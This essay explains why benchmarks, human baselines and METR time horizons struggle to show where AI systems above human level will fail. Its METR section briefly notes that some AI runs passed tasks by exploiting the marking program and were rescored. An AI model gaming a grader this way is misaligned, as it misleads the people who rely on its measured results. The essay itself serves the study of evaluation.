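# Why it is hard to say where an AI system above human level will fail

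## Benchmarks, human level and what it means to bound a capability

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by comparing them with people. Researchers write questions to which they know the answers, count how many a system gets right, and compare its score with people's scores on the same questions. This works as long as people can do the tasks themselves and recognise a wrong answer. That is no longer true in parts of mathematics, where the best systems of late 2026 solve problems that had defeated specialists. These systems still make mistakes, and anyone who wants to rely on them would like to know in advance where they will fail.

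Where an AI system will fail is really two questions, and a good answer to one may be of no use for the other. The first is about limits, meaning what the system cannot do however cleverly people use it. Governments and developers ask this about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The second is about reliability, meaning which tasks the system is likely to get wrong in ordinary use. A hospital that wants help reading scans would ask this.

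### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and gives an example of their influence. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat all other programs on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and its win set off the research on neural networks that led to today's systems.

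One example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Mathematicians write and vet the problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Under the procedure in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the system may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the 338 problems private, a common precaution against the problems appearing in training data, but OpenAI, which funded the work, has access to a subset.

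Scoring of this kind needs an answer key, which people write and can get wrong. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

A score also needs a point of comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the score or working time of people who attempted the same tasks under stated conditions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a baseline the institute measured in 2025. About forty mathematics students and specialists met at MIT and worked in eight teams, with 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not consult generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best systems on FrontierMath, solved five problems, or 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right.

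Even this careful baseline was quite uncertain. The competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results, which raised the average team to about 30% and the combined teams to 52%. But the same reweighting would have given o4-mini about 37% on the full benchmark, where it actually scored 19%. Participants might well have solved more problems with a week, since those who answered a survey had spent only around 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI settled on a wide range for the human baseline, "somewhere between 30-50%".

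### What "above human level" can mean

On the MIT problems o4-mini was above human level if the comparison is with the average team, and below it if the comparison is with all the teams together. The phrase has at least four senses in common use:

- Above the average annotator: the system scores higher than a typical person whom researchers paid to attempt the test.
- Above the best expert: it scores higher than the strongest individual, as when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.
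- Above a team with time and tools: it scores higher than specialists who can divide the work, look things up, run programs and take as long as they need.
- Above people on every task in a field: there is no task in the field at which any person or team does better.

Only the last sense concerns each task separately. The others compare totals, so a system can beat humans overall and still do worse than them on particular tasks, including easy ones. For example, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions models that advise walking to a nearby car wash to get one's car cleaned.

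Claims to have passed human level have also rested on poor baselines. SuperGLUE is a benchmark of ten tasks in understanding English. By 2023 humans had fallen to eighth on its leaderboard, and the best systems beat them on six of the ten tasks. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU stands for natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the human scores were produced. For six of the tasks, the benchmark's creators had hired online workers, trained them briefly, and taken the majority vote of five workers on 100 questions. The systems answered the full test sets, which for one task meant 3,245 yes-or-no questions. For another task, workers had earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

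The answer keys were also flawed. On a reading test called MultiRC, people scored 81.8 and the best system 89.6. Declerck and colleagues found a MultiRC item whose key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful reader loses a mark on such an item, whereas a system trained on similar data can pick up regularities that happen to match the key. The researchers also gave 25 people at a conference six items from a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The majority disagreed with the key on three of them.

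The "superhuman" systems had outscored hurried and sometimes badly paid workers, who had often seen only a small part of the test, and some of the answers used for marking were wrong. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there were no adequate grounds for claiming either that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better. Their verdict on the systems of 2023 has little bearing on those of 2026, but the point about baselines still applies. "Above human level" has no definite meaning until one knows who the people were, what they were given to work with and how their answers were marked.

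### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and approach the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Scores that are close but not high are called stagnation instead, since the systems may all be equally bad. The definition of saturation does not depend on human level, and a benchmark can still separate systems that all score above people.

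To measure how close the scores are, Akhtar and colleagues divided the gap between the best and fifth-best systems on each benchmark by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. They converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is near 0 when the systems are clearly apart and near 1 when they are indistinguishable. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had a high index (at least 0.7), and 14 of those reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show whether privacy helps.

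The count of 29 depends heavily on one technical choice. The standard error is calculated as if a benchmark of n questions had only √n, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. For a benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 94% and a fifth-best of 90%, using √400 = 20 questions gives a standard error of about 0.086 and a high index of 0.80. Using all 400 gives a standard error of 0.019 and a low index of about 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues report that the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changes between these two settings, but that only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same category. Their ranking is therefore much more robust than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index also measures only how close the scores are, so some of the 29 may be stagnant.

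FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in late 2024, is a clearer case. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the best score at 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and at 40.7% by the end of 2025. GPT-5 led in September 2025 with 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) records a best score of 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the 43 hardest problems. Because faulty problems were corrected in June 2026, earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable, and the corrections may account for part of the rise, though they cannot account for most of it.

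Epoch AI says reasoning benchmarks were usually text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that an expert can do in a few hours. It now considers this design obsolete and advises test-makers to drop at least one of its requirements, such as the requirement that experts do better than AI. Epoch AI has followed this advice itself. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Greg Burnham, presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, stated in the language of the proof checker Lean. A system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham comes close to calling the present a golden age of benchmarking, because there is more to find out about more capable models. He may be right about the number of interesting tests, but open problems provide no human score to compare a system's score with.

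### Lower bounds, upper bounds and failure regions

To say exactly what a test establishes, one can treat a system as a list of chances, one for each task. Fix the conditions of use: the prompt, the tools, the amount of computing. For each task t, let p(t) be the chance that the system succeeds on a fresh attempt under those conditions. These chances describe its reliability. Other conditions would give other chances, so let p*(t) be the chance of success under the best conditions of use that anyone knows. These chances describe its capability. Three definitions follow:

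- A lower bound is a level of capability that someone has shown the system to reach: p*(t) is at least L for a given task, or on average over a given set of tasks.
- An upper bound is a level of capability that someone has shown the system not to exceed: p*(t) is at most U, for a task or on average over a set.
- A failure region is the set of all tasks for which p(t) lies below a stated level q, under stated conditions.

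Developers have often used benchmarks to set rough upper bounds on what a system can do. If a system cannot do the simpler parts of a dangerous project, it presumably cannot complete the project. This inference only works while systems still do badly on the test, so it is lost once the benchmark is saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* forecasts that, if progress continues at its current pace, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

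A bound is a number and a failure region is a set of tasks, and the number does not determine the set. Suppose a firm has ten bookkeeping tasks, which its accountants have ordered from easiest to hardest, and two systems with these chances of success:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
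| System B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Both systems average 0.80, so a benchmark made of these ten tasks would rank them equal. With q at 0.5, A's failure region is tasks 9 and 10, and B's is tasks 2 and 6. Each system makes two mistakes on average in one pass through the list. If the firm has an accountant redo tasks 9 and 10 because they are the hardest, the accountant will catch an average of 1.6 of A's mistakes but only 0.1 of B's.

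The failure region also depends on the level q. A system with a 0.80 chance of success on every task has the same average, but its failure region is empty if q is 0.5 and contains all ten tasks if q is 0.9.

### The ability-difficulty curve

Nobody can measure p(t) separately for every task, so researchers look for a rule that gives it from something simpler. The most common rule comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and admissions tests. It gives each system one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance of success is then

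P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. For a system with θ = 2, and with a = 1, a task of difficulty 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A task of difficulty 4 gives 0.12 and one of difficulty −1 gives 0.95. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies an S-shaped curve of this kind to the scores of whole benchmarks. The difficulty of a benchmark is then the ability at which a system would score halfway up the curve, normally 50%.

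If the curve holds, a failure region contains every task harder than a certain point and no others. For the system just described, the chance of success drops below 50% for tasks with difficulty above 2, and below 90% for tasks with difficulty above about −0.2. System A in the table roughly fits this pattern, but System B does not if difficulty means difficulty for accountants. We could make the curve fit B by calling tasks 2 and 6 hard for it, but we would know to do that only after seeing B fail at them.

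Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across fields, which gives some reason to expect a single ability number to work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that this correlation lets the institute combine the scores into one index of capability. It leaves open whether the cause is some general ability or just companies working on every field at once. Either way, differences between fields remain. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

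### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that people cannot say where a system above human level will fail rests on five premises.

1. Human difficulty does not order a model's failures. A system may solve what people find hard and fail at what they find easy, an unevenness known as jaggedness. People who look for failures among the hard tasks will then look in the wrong place, like the accountant checking system B.
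2. Human yardsticks run out. A baseline needs people who can do the tasks, and for tasks beyond the best experts there is neither a human score nor a human working time.
3. People cannot mark the answers. Where examiners could not have produced an answer themselves, they may be unable to tell whether it is right, and failures then go uncounted.
4. Passing tests shows only a lower bound. A success proves that the system can do a task. A failure proves only that it did not do it under those conditions, and a better prompt or more computing might change the result.
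5. Ordinary test samples say little about rare failures. A system that fails once in a thousand attempts will get through a test of 100 tasks without a single failure about nine times in ten.

They are meant to support the conclusion that the available tests can neither show where an AI system above human level will fail nor place an upper bound on its capability.

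## Why difficulty for people does not predict where models fail

The first premise is that how hard a task is for people does not predict whether a model will fail at it. For people's own failures, difficulty is a good predictor. A teacher who sees a pupil solve quadratic equations does not go back to check that the pupil can add. The teacher can skip this check because people tend to find the same tasks hard, so tasks can be ranked by difficulty, and someone who succeeds at one task usually succeeds at those ranked well below it.

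People share this order of difficulty because they have similar brains and senses and learn most things in roughly the same sequence. Tests made for people assume this similarity. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that such tests, including bar exams, also assume that candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet. A language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, may pass with a very different mix of memory and reasoning than a person would use. In that case, its pass is weaker evidence than a person's of how it will do on tasks the exam left out.

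### How researchers came to notice jaggedness

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 working paper. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to develop and market a new product. The other was a brand strategy case that combined a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes, and the researchers chose it because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

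Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) summarises the results. On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and got quality ratings about 32% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the introduction. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. They evidently could not tell that this task was outside the frontier. But the experiment had only one such task, chosen for the purpose, so it does not show how common such tasks are.

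In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the same unevenness. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes him as saying that some things work very well, others fail badly, and "it's not always obvious which is which." Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and improve together as they grow up.

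Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested the idea on 32 models, using additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and text transformations. They gave each item a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. They based this on the number of carries for additions and the number of letters for anagrams. They put each item to the models in 15 phrasings.

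Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high in almost every case. The premise in its bluntest form was therefore wrong for these models, since people's sense of difficulty did predict, on average, which sums or anagrams a model would get wrong. But success on hard tasks did not guarantee success on easy ones. Mistakes occurred at every level of difficulty, except on the easier science questions, where GPT-4 was almost perfect. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models.

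### What current models get wrong

All of these models are now obsolete, and sums of this kind are no longer the problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, which differ in names, layout or other details but pose the same kind of task. Four people tried one question from each family without tools, typically taking about a minute, and the researchers kept the family only if at least three of them answered correctly.

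The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.3% on families that test mathematics and symbol manipulation and 90.2% on those that test vision. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 drops from 83.3% on mathematics and symbol manipulation to 62.4% on vision.

People were least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). The models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation and 83% on vision in single attempts. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the hardest categories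 for the models, though people found it among the easiest.

This appears to confirm the first premise, though the selection of questions probably exaggerates the reversal. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. To make a good model fail at logical deduction, a question writer presumably has to write something intricate, which people will also find hard, whereas an ordinary cluttered picture may be enough to make it miscount. This selection alone could produce some of the negative correlation.

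Comparisons on more ordinary tasks find weak or moderate agreement instead:

- *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language that test how well a system represents the meaning of texts. The rank correlation was 0.52.
- *RIDE* (2025) found about the same strength of agreement for mathematics problems. The correlation between human-rated difficulty and model accuracy was −0.52, so models did tend to do worse on problems that people rated harder.
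- In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people got right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.
- *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies in which models mark short school answers. How much human markers disagreed about a question had no reliable relation to how well models marked it.

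A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings (0.52² is 0.27). Human difficulty is therefore a weak guide to where a model will fail, though it is better for some kinds of task than for others, and it does not show that any area is safe. The premise is too strong as stated, but the correlation is still weak enough to undermine the teacher's inference.

Success on a similar task is not a much better guide to where a model will fail. If a model failed because it lacked some ability, it should fail on all four related questions in a family. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering an average question correctly four times running. If its failures on the four questions were unrelated, its chance of doing so on all four would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual figure was 80.5%, so its failures cluster only slightly. For each of the top twelve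 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one question.

### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is the way models receive text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A ten-letter word may reach the model as two or three tokens, which don't directly show its spelling. This would explain why models have had trouble with anagrams and letter counting. It may also contribute to their trouble with children's writing, for which *Autoscoring Anticlimax* gives tokens and unfamiliar spelling as likely reasons.

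Tokens probably explain few of the mistakes that the best models make now. A model can avoid the problem by spelling a word out before it answers, and longer reasoning helps a great deal with symbols. On mathematics and symbol manipulation, Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on the sixteen-answer measure when it reasoned at high rather than low effort. On vision, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to misreading images. They counted 132 slips in simple text procedures, 111 of them from the smallest, fastest models.

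The evidence about training data is more direct. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared models with human contestants on Japanese quiz questions. The models were much less accurate when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people's accuracy hardly changed. The human figures came from contests with buzzers, but that difference in conditions probably doesn't explain why a missing entry affected models so much more. Mitchell gives an older example, in which GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

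Familiar text can also mislead a model. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model answered the well-known version of a riddle whose wording they had changed, or accepted a false premise. A lack of text may cause other errors. Metz notes that the internet records comparatively little about the physical world, and chatbots have advised people to walk when they needed to take their car to a car wash or, in Metz's example, a repair shop.

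A third possible cause is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The system attempts thousands of problems, the program marks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This works well for mathematics and code, but less well for creative writing or philosophy, where nobody can write a good marking program. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such training may make models more uneven, but presents this as something to investigate.

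This explanation fits current models' strength in mathematics but not their weakness at counting, since the number of keys in a photograph is as easy to check as the solution of an equation. Perhaps developers' choice of which checkable tasks to train on matters more, and they have had stronger commercial reasons to choose code. For the older models they tested, Zhou and colleagues similarly suggested that developers who want higher benchmark scores add difficult examples to the training data, which then outweigh the easy ones.

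Mitchell sees a deeper cause in the limits of learning from language. People have bodies, seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do, whereas language models learned mainly by predicting text. She thinks their odd mistakes show that any picture of the world they have is unlike a human one. In one of her examples, a word problem, someone picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but when researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks of this kind, every model they tested did substantially worse. Another example is an image classifier that seemed good at recognising malignant skin lesions but relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions next to one.

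*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes the related argument that human intuitions about how a system's abilities will carry over from one task to another are badly off, because models lack the processes that produce human performance. For example, people monitor and correct their own work, and current models are poor at this. Both accounts explain why people's forecasts go wrong better than they explain any particular failure. Neither would have predicted that models would be worse at counting mugs than at logical deduction.

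Mitchell also says that skill at one thing predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. This is compatible with the finding that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, because that correlation is between systems. A system that scores higher on one benchmark tends to score higher on most others. Its mistakes still need not be on similar tasks, and the families in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that they often are not.

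### Google's index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure jaggedness. The tester first chooses a list of items to test, which may be cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the ways people actually use AI. For each item, the tester subtracts the human average from the system's score and divides by the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how much people vary. Results are capped at a limit, for instance 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across the list. A system that beats people by the same margin on every item has an index of 0.

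The worked example uses two tests. On AIME, a mathematics contest with a top score of 15, human contestants average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. Its result on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 was −1.02, below the human average. With two tests, the index is half the distance between the results, or about 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had results of 2.29 on AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, so its index was 0.91.

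Morris and colleagues meant this only as an illustration, but the index cannot show where a system above the human range fails. A system with perfect scores would get 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, and so would have an index of 0.47 despite making no mistakes. A system more than three standard deviations above people on every test would have an index of 0, whatever mistakes it still made. The index measures how much a system's profile differs from a human one, as Morris and colleagues intended.

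### Gans's model of what jaggedness costs users

The economist Joshua Gans studies jaggedness from the perspective of a user who knows a system's average quality but not its quality on the task at hand. In the model in his paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), tasks lie along a line, and the system has the right answer at scattered points. It has to estimate the answers between those points, and its estimates are least certain in the middle of a gap.

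Gans compares this to a bridge resting on pylons, with spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who considers an average over 6 metres unsafe would accept the bridge based on the 5-metre figure, when they should refuse it because the average underfoot is 6.8 metres.

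When the known points fall at random, the effect is larger. With an average of λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. The expected squared error in a gap is one sixth of its length, so the user's expected squared error is 1/(3λ), twice that for a gap of average length. If λ is 0.2, it is 1.67 rather than 0.83, and a user who can tolerate at most 1 should not rely on the system without seeing where the known points are. A user who could see them would rely on the system near those points and do the remaining tasks another way.

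Suppose the builders now double the number of pylons, so that the spans are 1 and 4 metres. The average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the long ones. Similarly, scaling up a system in this model reduces its errors but doesn't change their relative unevenness. This assumes that new knowledge falls as randomly as the old. Developers who aim their training at known gaps could do better.

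A benchmark samples tasks rather than gaps, so if its tasks resembled the user's, it would reflect the 6.8 metres in the bridge example, not the 5. Gans's revised version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), focuses on the problem that arises when the two sets of tasks differ. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the system handles worst the tasks an organisation uses most. Suppose a system gets 2% of invoices wrong and 20% of contracts. On a benchmark with 80% invoices and 20% contracts, its error rate is 5.6%. In a law firm with 30% invoices and 70% contracts, it is 14.6%.

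Gans wants providers to report scores by category so that organisations can do this calculation themselves. This would improve on a single score because the law firm could work out whether the system is worth having, but the firm still would not know which contracts to check. Gans also places tasks along a line and assumes that a system does about equally well on tasks that are close together. Judging by *Humanity's First Exam*, a model may perform very differently on tasks that look nearly identical to people.

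### Whether jaggedness is only a human point of view

A system arguably looks jagged only because people have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them. Morris and colleagues themselves call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Ranking tasks by how hard they are for language models would make people look jagged instead, because people can count mugs at a glance but may fail at a logic puzzle.

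The objection is correct, but it does not help anyone forecast a failure, because the people who decide which tasks to hand over know only how hard those tasks are for people. It does suggest looking for a different order of difficulty, and there are signs that models share one. In 122 families of *Humanity's First Exam*, at least two of the 18 models failed, and in 83 of these a single question accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 models failed the same version, while models rarely failed the other three.

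Two further studies support this. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models give similar estimates of how hard exam questions are, but that these estimates differ from the difficulty students actually have. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of systems and found that the systems had similar relative strengths and weaknesses, differing mainly in overall level. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities, and planning and keeping track of hidden objects among the weakest.

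So a buyer can learn something about a new model from the failures of older ones, and may learn more from scales that describe what a task demands. Even a perfect ordering would leave some uncertainty, because about half of the shortfall on the sixteen-answer measure comes from questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. For these, one can only give a chance of success.

### Whether jaggedness is disappearing

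A more serious challenge is that jaggedness may be temporary. Morris and colleagues expect it to last but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might train away its own weaknesses. Metz reports that many of the flaws Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 are gone, and quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that the valleys are closing. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that the gap is instead growing, because the best performance keeps rising while the worst stays well below human level. Coey also warns people who judge AI by its worst mistakes that by the time these are no worse than human ones, the system will be far beyond people on average.

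To settle this, researchers would need a fixed set of easy tasks, chosen without regard to what any model gets wrong, and would have to give it to one generation of models after another. If jaggedness is narrowing, errors on the easy tasks should disappear, and the distance between a model's best and worst categories should shrink. No such series exists in quite this form. The nearest thing is a comparison of successive versions on *Humanity's First Exam*, using the chance of sixteen right answers in a row:

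| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Vision | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 |

In both pairs the difference roughly halved. All four models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not obviously favour the newer ones. This is good evidence that the difference narrowed on weaknesses already known in mid-2026. It is little evidence about weaknesses nobody had thought to test, which matter most to someone about to use a model for something new.

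The remaining failures are also hard to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores imply that it got about eleven of the 544 questions wrong on every attempt, and almost everything else right every time. The answer key may be wrong on a few of those eleven. The eleven questions are spread over roughly ten families, and the model could solve at least one other version in each family. Someone who tried only that version would have seen only correct answers.

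## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

The second premise is that measures of difficulty based on human performance stop working beyond some point. The best-known measure based on human working time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, which it calls the system's 50% time horizon.

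METR's scale, which measures task difficulty by how long people take, became unreliable at about 16 hours, although people can do much longer tasks. In principle, hours seem to have an advantage over percentage scores because they have no upper limit like 100%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Every task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result.

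METR first determines how long each task takes a human. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours. If nobody tried a task, or nobody succeeded, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable measured time.

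The people METR hires have never seen the project, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire.

Next, METR has each AI system attempt every task several times. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the marking program and rescore them. The horizon does not depend on how long the system takes. Systems are typically several times faster than a person when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can work alone for two hours.

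Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Alexander Barry's 2026 research note for METR gives the formula, which is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ability-difficulty curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of h as the ability.

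Suppose a system succeeds in 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its odds, meaning successes per failure, are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. The formula sets the odds equal to (h/t)^β, so (h/0.5)^β = 4 and (h/8)^β = 1/4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^β = 16, so β is 1 and h, the 50% horizon, is two hours. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or half an hour, which matches the assumed 80% success rate on half-hour tasks.

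No curve fits the results of all 228 tasks, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble others, so that a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random from those it has and refits the curve. A wide interval means the horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

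### Why the interval widens for the best systems

The example above can be extended to show what happens when a system solves most of the longest tasks. The success rates in this table are invented, and the horizons follow from the formula:

| System | Success on half-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% | 20% | 2.0 hours | 0.5 hours |
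| Weaker, better on long tasks | 80% | 30% | 2.8 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Stronger | 90% | 60% | 15 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Stronger, better on long tasks | 90% | 70% | 46 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Stronger, better on short tasks | 95% | 60% | 12 hours | 2.7 hours |

Raising the success rate on the eight-hour tasks by ten percentage points adds less than an hour to the weaker system's 50% horizon but triples the stronger system's. The weaker system's horizon lies between two task lengths it attempted, while the stronger system's lies beyond the longest task, where there are no results and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the suite has only ten eight-hour tasks, success on one more of them is enough to raise the rate by ten points.

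METR's real estimates have behaved in the same way. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). For Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The upper end of its interval was 60 hours, or five times the estimate (*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*).

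Too few unsolved tasks remained to estimate the figure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five.

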